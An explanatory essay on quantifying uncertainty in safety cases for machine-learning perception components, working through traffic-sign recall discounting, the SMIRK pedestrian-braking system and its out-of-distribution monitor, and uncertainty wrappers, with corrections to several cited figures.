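Herd and Burton treat the recall measurement as Bob's opinion, and first discount it by the network's calibration. They measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability the network gave and the actual outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. The squared differences for the construction signs add up to 2.148 and average about 0.004. Herd and Burton treat this score as disbelief that the network is well calibrated, so t is 0.995. The discount widens the interval to between 0.94 and 0.994.

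The other discount is for data coverage. Testers list the conditions that matter, such as time of day, rain and road surface, and count how many combinations of them occur in the data. Herd and Burton tried assumed values from 99.999% down to 90% rather than measuring the benchmark's coverage. The interval hardly changes until coverage falls to 99%, where its lower end is 0.91. At 90% coverage, the lower end is 0.70.

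We can turn each opinion back into counts to see how the discounts change the evidence. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) gives the conversion as r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u. We applied it to the discounted opinions to get the last two columns below.

| Doubts included | Printed interval | Equivalent number of images | Confidence that recall is above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
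| Sample size | 0.956 to 0.991 | 480 | 99.9% |
| Sample size and calibration | 0.94 to 0.994 | 226 | 98% |
| The same, with 99% coverage | 0.91 to 1.00 | 105 | 88% |
| The same, with 90% coverage | 0.70 to 1.00 | 16 | 44% |

The discounts reduce the amount of evidence but leave the ratio of hits to misses at 47 to 1, so the upper end of the interval rises as the lower end falls. Herd and Burton conclude that a safety assessor should assume a recall of at most 94%.

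### Checking the arithmetic

Some of Herd and Burton's printed figures are wrong. Their formula gives an uncertainty of 2 ÷ 482, or about 0.004, for the calibration opinion, but they print 0.0002, which is the result of dividing by the size of the whole test set instead of the 480 construction signs. With the correct value, the calibration discount leaves the equivalent of 155 images, not 226.

The intervals labelled 95% are really 99% intervals. For 470 hits and 10 misses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.962 to 0.989, but the lower bound given is 0.956. A companion paper, *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024), supports this. It reports 500 hits and 10 misses on the same task, with a 95% lower bound of 0.964. Thirty extra images cannot explain the difference between 0.964 and 0.956.

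These two errors happen to cancel. With both corrected, the 95% interval after the calibration discount has a lower bound of about 94.3%, so the recommended 94% still holds.

The total of 2.148 is also puzzling, because the ten misses alone should contribute at least 2.5. When the network misses a construction sign, it has given some other sign at least as high a probability, so its probability for "construction sign" is at most 0.5 and the squared difference is at least 0.25. Herd and Burton may have used the probability of whichever sign the network chose, which would not give the score they define.

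### Does poor calibration make the count less trustworthy?

Herd and Burton argue that bad calibration can cause misclassifications, which make the counts of hits and misses incorrect and so bias the recall. A network with distorted scores may choose the wrong sign, but if it misses a construction sign as a result, that miss is already one of the ten. The testers compared the network's final choice with the label on each image, so overconfident scores would not make the count incorrect, though wrong labels or running the wrong version of the network would.

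Engineers can change the network's calibration without changing any of its decisions. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw outputs by one number before converting them into probabilities. This makes the scores more or less extreme but keeps them in the same order, so it does not affect classification accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Suppose engineers flatten the scores until the network gives 0.8 to each construction sign it finds and 0.1 to each one it misses. It still finds the same 470 signs and misses the same 10, but the Brier score rises to about 0.056, and the discount leaves the equivalent of about 30 images instead of 226.

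The Brier score also measures more than calibration. A network that gives every answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The discount would reduce 480 test images to fewer than 20, although the network's probabilities are as high as they should be.

Better recall also does not necessarily come with better calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration in modern networks got worse even as their classification errors fell. An assessor who applied the discount could therefore give the network that misses fewer signs a lower bound than the one that misses more.

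So the calibration step treats the component's predictive uncertainty as if it were doubt about the evidence. Calibration does matter for other claims. If the highway pilot combines the network's score with a map of known roadworks, an inflated score can lead to a wrong decision later, so the safety case needs a claim about the scores, supported by its own tests. Calibration may also indicate changes in recall on the road. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites earlier findings that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate when the inputs differ from the training data. An assessor who saw calibration worsen in operation would have reason to suspect that recall had fallen too, and should lower the estimate of recall. The discount instead keeps the ratio at 47 to 1 and makes a recall of nearly 100% more plausible than before.

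### What a gap in coverage does to recall

Poor coverage, by contrast, is a good reason for an assessor to doubt a test, but the discount can be too large. Discounting by a trust of t leaves testers with the equivalent of fewer than 2t ÷ (1 − t) images, however many they use. At 90% coverage the limit is 18, so a test with a million images would count as fewer than 18.

Škorić and colleagues, who study reputation systems for online services, object that trust discounting has no natural interpretation in terms of evidence. They propose multiplying the counts by a factor instead. A factor of 0.9 would leave 432 of the 480 images, whereas Herd and Burton's rule leaves 16 after both discounts. The choice of rule would then affect the interval far more than anything Herd and Burton measured.

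Neither rule takes account of how often the untested conditions occur. If they make up 10% of driving and the network's recall in them is a, its overall recall is

0.9 × 0.979 + 0.1 × a

which lies between 0.88 and 0.98. Sampling error lowers the bottom of that range by only a point or two, so the discounted figure of 0.70 is far below the worst case. But 10% of the combinations could also make up 40% of driving. The overall recall could then be as low as 0.59, and 0.70 would not be cautious enough.

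The assumed 90% coverage is about the most this benchmark could have. Herd and Burton's example list of seven conditions yields 167 pairs of values, such as "rain" with "evening", and 16 of them include "night". Stallkamp and colleagues recorded only in the daytime, so the benchmark can contain at most 151 of the pairs, or about 90%. If one instead counts full combinations of all seven conditions, a quarter of them are at night, so coverage can be no higher than 75%.

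Herd and Burton call their work preliminary. They say that the curves represent "subjective trust", and that researchers still have to check empirically how well they capture the statistical uncertainty. One way would be to apply the method to many networks whose recall in operation later became known, and count how often the intervals contained that recall. Until somebody does such a check, nobody will have shown that the 95% intervals, once discounted, contain the true recall 95% of the time.

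In the companion paper, Herd and colleagues handle doubt about conditions differently. They ask how likely it is that the camera and the weather are as specified, how well the network performs if they are, and how safe the car is if they are not. The answers combine in the same way as in Ord and colleagues' equation for the particle collider. They judged the assumption about the conditions very likely, with an expected value of 0.911, and the expected recall was 0.979. They assumed that they knew nothing about the remaining case, for which the expected value is 0.5. Ordinary probability gives

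0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94

The reported expected value is 0.98, with a lower bound of 0.896. The expected value can be that high only if nearly all the uncommitted belief counts as success, so someone who read only that figure would not learn that the argument contained no evidence about a broken camera or unexpected weather. This approach still improves on discounting, because the assessor has to say what happens when an assumption fails.

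### Sixteen signs, thirty pictures each

All the calculations so far treat the 480 images as independent, but the images are not. Stallkamp and colleagues cut the images from video recorded while driving past signs. They kept 30 images of each physical sign and put all 30 in the same part of the benchmark, so the 480 test images show only 16 construction signs.

Errors on images of the same sign tend to occur together. The program that won the 2011 competition for which the benchmark was made classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, and a single overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for over 15% of its errors. If Herd and Burton's ten misses cluster in the same way, the test contains much less information than 480 separate signs would, and even the first interval, with no discounts, is too narrow.

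But an approaching car also sees a sign many times. The network missed only ten images in total, and each sign had 30, so it must have recognised each of the 16 signs in at least 20 images. A highway pilot that needed to recognise each sign only once would have found all 16. Sixteen successes out of 16 give a 95% interval that starts at about 0.80. The same test supports a recall of 98% per image, with an interval that is too narrow, or 100% per sign, with a very wide one. An assessor has to decide which of these the safety claim is about, and neither discount helps with that.

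### Estimating failures region by region

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build the frequency of each condition into the estimate from the start. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate the probability λ that the component misclassifies the next input:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

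Opᵢ is the probability that the next input comes from region i, and λᵢ is the component's failure rate there. Dong and colleagues make the regions small enough that all the inputs in one should have the same correct answer. They estimate from data how often inputs fall in each region and estimate the failure rate by testing the component on random inputs from that region. They then add up the results, carrying the statistical uncertainty in both estimates through to the total. Only wrong final answers count as failures, so the component's scores and their calibration don't affect the result.

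Dong and colleagues demonstrated the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 regions. The component's average failure rate across the regions was 0.30%, but this rose to 0.49% when each region was weighted by how often inputs fall in it, because the component made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where many of the data points lay. Photographs have far too many possible regions to test them all, so they compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the frequencies from these, and test a random sample of regions. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign.

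Herd has since adopted a similar approach. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate opinion for each combination of weather and time of day, which engineers can update in operation, and weights it by how often the combination occurs. In a test on American road images, a detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a recall of 65.3%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22. That small sample still puts recall in those conditions at roughly 10% to 44%, well below the overall figure. Weighting the separate opinions gave the same overall recall as pooling all the data, but with 21 times as much uncommitted uncertainty.

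Weighting by region makes an assessor state where there is little evidence, which a single discount for coverage does not. The weighting still depends on having the right list of conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp acknowledge that their overall figure leaves out situations nobody has encountered or thought of, and that dozens of conditions would produce so many combinations that many would have little data. They also count every missed person equally, although missing someone close to the car is more dangerous than missing someone far away.

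Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent real operation, but they admit that this may not hold, since developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of input. The German benchmark also differs from real operation, because it has exactly 30 images of every sign and no rare kinds of sign. In regions that contain no data, nobody knows the correct answer, so Dong and colleagues assume that the component's own majority vote is correct. If the component is consistently wrong in such a region, the calculation records no failures there.

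This may partly explain a discrepancy in the demonstration with points on a square. The component got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, nearly four times the weighted estimate of 0.49%, although both figures should measure the same thing if the test points are representative. Dong and colleagues give an upper confidence bound that is also 0.49%. They seem to have added a multiple of the variance where their formula requires its square root. Correcting this would raise the bound to about 0.9%, still only half the measured error.

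The statistical uncertainty in Dong and colleagues' result covers the sampling within regions and the estimated frequencies. For photographs, it covers only the choice of which regions to test. It does not include doubts about the labels, the list of conditions or whether the data represent real operation. Dong and colleagues leave those doubts to the safety case, where the main argument is about how rigorously the developers carried out each step of the estimate.

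## A pedestrian detector with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs

The traffic-sign classifier gave an answer to every picture, even unfamiliar ones. Developers can add a monitor that checks whether an input resembles the training data and overrules the component when the input does not. This manages part of the component's own uncertainty, because the system no longer acts on the out-of-distribution inputs that the monitor recognises. But the safety case must then also claim that the monitor stops the inputs it should and lets the rest through, and the assessor has to find evidence for that claim too.

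*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a component with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a commercial driving simulator. A Swedish research institute and several companies built it as a public demonstration, following AMLAS, a guide to safety cases for machine learning. They warn against ever using it in a real car.

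### How SMIRK decides to brake

A radar tracks objects in front of the car. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a detector, a small version of the YOLOv5 network. The detector draws a box around each possible pedestrian and gives the box a score. Scores above 0.448 count as detections. The developers chose this threshold using 27,843 validation images, on which it gave about one false detection per thousand images.

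The monitor then examines the part of the image inside the box. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers (1,024 in this case) and rebuilds the picture from them. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it should rebuild similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. Its score is the average squared difference between the n pixel values x of the original and the values x′ of the copy:

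E = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If E is above 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection. The validation images included some plain cylinders, representing non-pedestrian objects, and the developers chose the threshold so that the monitor would reject roughly as many images as there were cylinders. The rejected images are not necessarily the ones with cylinders. The threshold also depends on the proportion of cylinders in the development data, about 0.23%, and nobody knows the proportion of strange objects on a real road.

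The detector in the first section had a fallback that slowed the car when uncertainty was high. In SMIRK, by contrast, when the monitor rejects a detection, the car does not brake by itself and leaves braking to the driver. The developers judged missing a pedestrian to be a more severe hazard than braking suddenly for a traffic cone. They chose this design because an attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, whereas nobody in the car can counteract sudden braking. The monitor checks only what the detector has already classified as a pedestrian, so it cannot find people the detector missed, and each pedestrian it wrongly rejects adds another miss.

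### With and without the monitor

The simulator offers eight human figures and five plain shapes. Each figure walked or ran through the same 616 scenarios, which varied in speed, angle and distance, and each shape crossed the road 20 times. Borg and colleagues used different figures and shapes for training, internal testing and final verification. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the cylinder. The internal test used another man and woman in similar clothes, spheres and cones. For the final verification, engineers who had not developed the model used a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

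| | Limit | Internal test: detector alone | Internal test: with monitor | Verification: detector alone | Verification: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

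The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections in both tests, but with the monitor it stays well under. The published counts imply that the detector mistook 1,144 of the 2,000 images of shapes for pedestrians, and that the monitor rejected all of them. The monitor also rejected some correctly detected pedestrians, only 21 in the internal test but 2,762 in the verification, which had one and a half times as many images.

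Another problem with the last row is that it compares the results with a limit of 3%, while the requirement as first written allows two or more misses in 1% of such runs. The detector alone meets both limits, but with the monitor it meets only the 3% limit.

### The construction worker

Borg and colleagues also give results for men, women and children separately. Since the verification data contain one figure of each kind, these are really results for three figures:

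| Figure | Images in which the detector found it | Rejected by the monitor | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Construction worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |

The results beyond 50 metres are identical with and without the monitor, so all of these rejections happened within that distance. About 87,000 images within 50 metres show a pedestrian. The three figures followed the same routes, so about 29,000 of those images should show the construction worker, which puts the miss rate for the construction worker at about 9%, above the limit of 7%. The overall miss rate of 3.2% does not show this. Borg and colleagues separately check only children, whom they consider the most difficult group, and the system passes that check.

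Before the monitor intervened, the detector missed the construction worker in only 54 of more than 67,000 images. The monitor arguably did what its requirement asks, which is to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, except that these detections were correct. SMIRK's stated operating conditions include road workers, but its training data contain none. SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever they look like, and with that training data the two requirements conflict. Adding the construction worker to the training data would probably help, but the developers would then need a new unfamiliar person to test with, and the simulator has only eight figures.

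Tests of the whole braking system did not reveal the problem. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment every time and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked in the other 13 scenarios, which used shapes. The testers then repeated all 38 with small random changes, and these runs passed too. The construction worker appears in four scenarios, or eight runs with the repeats. If the monitor rejected the worker on one approach in ten, there would still be a 43% chance of seeing no rejections in eight runs. One rejection is enough to do harm, since SMIRK then ignores the object for the rest of the approach.

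### Which limits belong to the component

Some of the limits that Borg and colleagues report are faults of the component. The autoencoder cannot reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, probably because few training images show anyone that near, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The detector is weaker when part of the pedestrian is outside the picture. During verification it missed the pedestrian in 165 of 1,031 such images, and adding the monitor raised the number of misses to 226. The detector also misses many children more than 80 metres away, where a child is only a few pixels tall, although SMIRK does not have to detect anyone at that distance.

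The choice of input to the monitor also limits the component. An autoencoder that received the whole image gave promising results for nightfall and heavy fog, but plain shapes made too little difference to its error. The developers therefore gave it only the contents of the box, stretched to a standard size. That version rejects pyramids, but all the tests were in clear daylight, so they do not show whether it would detect nightfall.

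Other limits concern the argument and would remain even if the component were perfect. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the objects other than pedestrians vary very little. All human figures share one radar signature and all shapes share another, simpler one, which may have affected the tests of the whole system. The operating conditions allow at most one pedestrian, no other traffic and a speed of up to 70 km/h. Borg and colleagues have not systematically examined how much of the safety case would hold for a real car. They also count the companies' fear of liability as a threat to validity, because it led the project to hide who had contributed what.

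The way false detections are counted also limits the argument. A detection counts as false if its box overlaps too little with the correct one, even when there is a person inside. After the monitor had removed the shapes, all the remaining false detections were of this kind, and it would have been right to brake for them. An assessor who read the count as a rate of needless braking would misunderstand which claim it supports.

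### Four levels of uncertainty

The monitor's rejection rate for the construction worker rests on more than 67,000 images, yet it says little about construction workers in general. The scale that Burton and Herd take from Dow, an economist, keeps such doubts apart, because each level questions something that the level before it takes for granted:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example from SMIRK's monitor |
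|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, because of chance variation | Whether the next image of the worker gives an error above 0.004 |
| 2 | The estimate, given the evidence | How close the measured 3.8% is to the long-run rate for this figure in these scenarios |
| 3 | The completeness of the evidence | Whether one worker and four shapes can represent everything else |
| 4 | The structure that produces the outcomes | Whether a poor reconstruction has anything to do with the detector's mistakes |

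Statistics can measure the uncertainty at the first two levels. At level 3 an assessor may still assign subjective probabilities. At level 4 the assessor may only be able to judge that one account of the system is better founded than another. Burton and Herd stop at four levels, although one could go on forever asking how sure one is of the previous answer.

Burton and Herd combine the levels with grades of severity from Bradley and Drechsler. Certainty means full knowledge of the real system. Uncertainty is mild if there is enough information for a precise judgement, such as a well-founded probability, and severe if there is only enough for a partial or imprecise one. Ignorance means there is too little for any judgement. For SMIRK's monitor, the uncertainty is mild at level 2, even allowing for the similarity of images from the same scenario, but severe at level 3. Burton and Herd call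 confidence in a safety argument high only if the uncertainty is no worse than mild at all four levels, so a narrow confidence interval cannot make up for a poor choice of test objects.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Burton and Herd apply the scale to a safety argument for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. One of the argument's claims is that measures built around the network, including a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, sufficiently reduce the effect of its remaining errors. In a table, they examine the context, evidence and inference behind this claim, which are the three places where an argument can fail. The table is an expert analysis without measurements, but SMIRK's results illustrate each entry.

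The context entry concerns the meaning of "unfamiliar". To define an unfamiliar input, engineers must first define the familiar ones, which for a pedestrian detector means describing everyone who might be in the road. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, a talk on the same analysis, Burton (2023) asks whether people agree on what a pedestrian is, where pedestrians might appear and how they might behave. Burton and Herd rate this uncertainty as severe and possibly as ignorance, at level 4. Burton calls the underlying difficulty a specification paradox. Engineers use machine learning because they cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like, but they need something close to that description to say where the component is safe.

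SMIRK's developers avoided most of this because they could treat the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue as the complete list of pedestrians. But the monitor did not apply their definition. Its autoencoder used only pixel values, and by that measure some images of the construction worker, whom the developers counted as a pedestrian, were as unusual as a cone, which they did not. Burton and Herd list the difficulty of interpreting neural networks as a second source of uncertainty about the context, and this seems a fair example of it.

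### Testing for the unexpected

Burton and Herd see two obstacles to collecting the evidence. Unfamiliar inputs are rare in ordinary driving, and without a good definition of them it is hard to say which ones a test should include. They expect experiments to give sound statistics for the conditions the testers chose, but justifying that choice, at levels 3 and 4, is harder. They suggest dedicated tests with synthetic or altered images, as in SMIRK.

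SMIRK's monitor rejected all 1,144 false detections of shapes, but these came from only four kinds of shape, just as the 480 images in the traffic-sign test came from 16 signs. Counting each kind as one trial, four successes out of four give a 95% interval that starts at about 40%. Even that is optimistic, because the interval assumes that the developers drew the four shapes at random from everything that might be mistaken for a pedestrian. They took them from the simulator's catalogue, and a detector on a real country road is more likely to encounter a scarecrow or a deer than one of those shapes.

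A monitor in operation also produces a record of its alarms, and it is tempting to take a low alarm rate as good news. Let q be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its rate of false alarms on familiar inputs. Then

alarm rate = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Suppose that f is 0.4% and the monitor raises an alarm on 0.5% of inputs. This could happen if one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches them all, or if one in ten is unfamiliar and it catches only 1.4% of them. In the first case the component never acts on an unfamiliar input, while in the second it acts on unfamiliar inputs that make up about 10% of all inputs. More months of the same record would give a more exact alarm rate but would not help to tell the two cases apart.

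To tell them apart, the assessor needs evidence from outside the record. Tests with inputs known to be unfamiliar give an estimate of s, at least for the kinds tested. Reviewers can also check a random sample of the inputs that raised no alarm. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect to find about 99 unfamiliar inputs if the monitor misses nearly all of them, and none if it catches them all. The problem of definition returns here because the reviewers have to recognise unfamiliar inputs, although people can often do this without a definition.

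### Whether unfamiliar inputs cause the failures that matter

A monitor could detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still do little for safety. Burton and Herd write in their entry on inference that nobody knows how much such inputs contribute to the overall failure rate, because a neural network's errors are difficult to trace to their causes. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector gets 100 of them wrong, along with 495 of the 99,000 familiar ones. A perfect monitor would prevent only 100 of the 595 errors and would reject nine correct answers for every wrong one.

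In SMIRK, the detector often got the unfamiliar shapes wrong, so rejecting them helped. But it was nearly always right about the construction worker, who was also unfamiliar. Pedestrians at the edge of the picture were difficult for the detector whether or not their clothes were familiar, and a monitor that only checks detections could not help with the pedestrians the detector missed. The monitor rejected all the shapes the detector got wrong, but also 1.4% of the correctly detected pedestrians. The test results alone do not settle whether this makes the car safer, because that also depends on how often a real car would meet each, how much harm each error does and how often the driver brakes in time.

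In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor, which they apply to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the system is within its stated operating conditions, the second whether an input resembles the training data, and the third whether the model is likely to be wrong. For SMIRK, the first should react to nightfall, the second to the construction worker, and the third not to the construction worker but to a cone that the detector misclassifies as a person. Dario and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to a model's actual errors. A monitor aimed directly at errors avoids the need to infer them from unfamiliarity, but somebody still has to show that it predicts errors in conditions where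 nobody has yet seen any.

### How well monitors carry over to new conditions

Between SMIRK's internal test and its verification, the number of correctly detected pedestrians that the monitor rejected rose from 21 to 2,762, nearly all because of one new pedestrian figure. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give reasons to expect such surprises in their review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They conclude that a monitor's measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose. Monitors trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs may do well on similar ones and poorly on new kinds. They also cite a comparison of several methods in which none was best across all the datasets and models.

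Inputs that differ only slightly from the training data remain the hardest to catch. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment where a large model trained on images and text recognised more than 90% of such cases, but the researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar classes. To do the same on the road, developers would need to know in advance which unfamiliar things the detector will encounter. Making a monitor sensitive to small differences can also cause its accuracy to fall sharply when there is slight noise or a minor change of setting.

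The review mostly summarises experiments on collections of images, and it notes that few researchers have checked such monitors in safety-critical uses. It is therefore better evidence for caution about a monitor's test results than for any particular figure for how much performance drops. Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" as "unsafe", since an autonomous system can meet something new and handle it well, even though the safety case offers no assurance for that situation. An alarm therefore means that the existing evidence may not apply to an input, although the component may still be right about it.

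### What the remedies cost

Burton and Herd's most radical suggestion is to simplify the task so that the component detects every obstacle, human or not. It would then no longer matter whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) examines the related question of what information a self-driving car's detector needs to extract about objects, including those outside its trained classes. Detecting every obstacle would have a serious drawback for SMIRK, because its developers count braking for an animal or a traffic cone as a hazard in itself, and the system would now do that by design. Such a detector would suit a slow delivery robot much better than a car at 70 km/h, because the robot can stop for anything without endangering whoever is behind it.

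They also suggest narrower operating conditions, which make the familiar inputs easier to describe and the tests easier to complete, but the system less useful. SMIRK shows how far the conditions may have to be narrowed. Even on an empty country road in clear daylight, with a single pedestrian, its safety case is long and the construction worker is still a problem. Restrictions also have to be enforced. If SMIRK may operate only in daylight, somebody or something must detect dusk and switch it off, and the safety case must include a claim about that too.

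Synthetic tests are cheap and can include events too dangerous to stage, but Burton and Herd warn that such data may not match the real environment and may not reveal unknown causes of failure. For the inference, they propose a systematic safety analysis, with experiments on whether unfamiliar inputs lead to wrong outputs and how often such inputs occur in operation. Engineers can study whether these inputs cause wrong outputs in a simulator, and SMIRK's published counts already partly answer that question, but measuring how often they occur requires real traffic. If one encounter in 10,000 involves something unfamiliar, engineers would have to record about a million encounters to collect 100 examples, and people would have to find those examples without relying on the monitor under test.

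Burton and Herd also propose starting with tight restrictions and loosening them as observations from operation accumulate. They think a convincing argument may be possible when the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the component well, or when the component is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. When the environment, task and component are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. Adding a monitor does not change a developer's situation, because showing that the monitor works requires much of the same knowledge of the environment that was missing.

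## Traffic signs and construction cones: using uncertainty data gathered in operation

A car in operation produces data about its own uncertainty, and engineers can use these data in two ways. They can design the car to use the data in responding to the current input, as in SMIRK, where a monitor can reject a detection. They can also use the data to revise their belief in the safety case. A single blurred picture of a stop sign is a good reason for the car to slow down, but it gives engineers little reason to doubt a safety case that allowed for some blurred pictures. They have more reason to doubt it if, over a month, twice as many pictures are blurred as the tests led them to expect.

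### A wrapper around the classifier

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) developed the uncertainty wrapper, a second, simpler model that estimates how likely a classifier's answer for the current input is to be wrong. It treats the classifier as a black box and works from conditions that people can name and observe, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), which applies the method to numerical medical data, notes that the wrapper may also use information that the classifier never receives.

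*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build an uncertainty wrapper. An algorithm uses labelled images to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, choosing the questions that best separate the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. The tree sorts images into groups, one of which might be "daylight, light rain, clean lens". The engineers then run the classifier on fresh images, count its errors in each group and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. In operation, the wrapper finds the current image's group and outputs that group's bound. Because the tree consists of plain questions, an expert on road weather can read it and object to it.

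The tree can give very different bounds to two almost identical images that fall on either side of a threshold for rain. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) tries to reduce this drawback.

A wrapper also checks whether the car is within the classifier's intended scope. If the classifier is intended for use in Germany, the car's GPS position can help with this check. Suppose the group's bound is 1% and there is a 2% chance that the car is out of scope. If every out-of-scope answer counts as wrong, the combined bound is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%.

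### Ten pictures of the same sign

Groß and colleagues tested the wrapper on the German traffic-sign benchmark from the earlier example. They used its training images, which come in series of about 30 for each sign. They divided 1,307 series among training, calibration and testing, and took ten successive images from each series used for calibration or testing. They added nine simulated disturbances, including haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations.

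The classifier got 7.89% of single images wrong. Taking a vote across the images seen so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% once all ten images were included. If errors on successive images were independent, a vote across ten images would be wrong at most about 0.06% of the time, because at least five of the ten would have to be misclassified. The measured rate is over 60 times higher because the same dirt or glare affects successive images.

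It is therefore a mistake to multiply the uncertainties of successive images, although some published methods assume the independence that this requires. Multiplying the uncertainties of ten images at 5% each would give about 1 in 10 trillion. Groß and colleagues found this rule highly overconfident. Taking the highest uncertainty was safe but much too pessimistic, and taking the lowest tended to select estimates that were too optimistic. They instead gave the decision tree new questions about the series, such as what share of the images agree with the vote and how many different answers have come up. With the vote and these questions, the wrapper put 65.9% of cases in its best group, with an error bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. That was almost twice as many cases as the original wrapper put in its best group using single images, and the bound was less than half as high.

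### What the two percentages mean

The 0.72% means that, in the best group of conditions, at most 72 of the classifier's answers in 10,000 should be wrong. This is predictive uncertainty, and a car can act on it. For example, if the car slows down whenever the bound exceeds 1%, it can proceed normally in at least 65.9% of cases.

The 99.9% is the level of confidence in the calculation, which is one part of assurance uncertainty. If the engineers repeated the calibration many times, each time with a new random sample of images, at least 999 in 1,000 of the bounds would be no lower than the group's real error rate. The engineers can lower the bound without changing the classifier if they accept less confidence. For a group of 1,000 images with no errors, the bound is 0.69% at 99.9% confidence and 0.30% at 95%.

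The confidence level also applies to each group separately. The tree in the study could split the data up to eight times in a row, which allows as many as 256 groups. With 256 groups and independent samples, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be about 23%.

Neither percentage covers the assumptions behind the calculation. The images have to represent real driving, but the weather in this study was simulated. The labels have to be correct. In operation, the system has to recognise the conditions correctly, because a faulty rain sensor would assign images to the wrong group. The car also has to be within scope, which Groß and colleagues assumed by using only in-scope images and leaving out the scope check. The bound is an average over the group, so a sign half covered by a sticker gets the same 0.72% as a clean one if the tree has no question about stickers.

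The usual way of calculating such a bound also treats the calibration images as independent, but the roughly 110,000 images showed only 392 signs, each in 28 simulated settings. If each sign counted as a single trial, the bound would be 1.7% at 99.9% confidence even with no errors. Counting this way is too strict because the settings differ, but the effective number of trials must lie between 392 and 110,000. The extended wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on the test images. This is good evidence that the method works on data of this kind, but the test images came from the same benchmark as the calibration images and had the same simulated weather.

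### From runtime estimates to a safety case

Showing that the car is safe enough takes more than a bound on one group of images. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how test results and runtime checks can support a single claim. In its invented example, a component looks for stop signs on public streets in Germany. The claim is that it misses a stop sign without raising a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, at 99.99% confidence. If it is tested on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149.

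That limit assumes that the car never leaves the intended scope. Let T be the upper bound on the miss rate from tests, O the probability that the car is out of scope, D the share of misses that a runtime check catches, and E the share of out-of-scope cases that the car detects. Then

probability of an unnoticed miss ≤ T × (1 − O − D) + O × (1 − E)

Kläs and colleagues assume that the component misses every sign when it is used out of scope, because nobody can test it on a representative sample of everything it was not meant for. They set O at 0.05%, which would be estimated from fleet data and by experts. For D, they suppose a runtime check, such as an uncertainty wrapper, catches 85 of about 200 misses, and they use 30% as a cautious lower bound. For E, they suppose half of the out-of-scope cases are trips abroad and GPS detects 99% of these.

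Wrong labels make the limit stricter. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and each could hide a miss, the assessor has to add 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate from the tests.

| Included in the calculation | Highest permitted T | The same, if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Runtime check that catches 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
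| GPS check as well | 0.25% | 0.15% |

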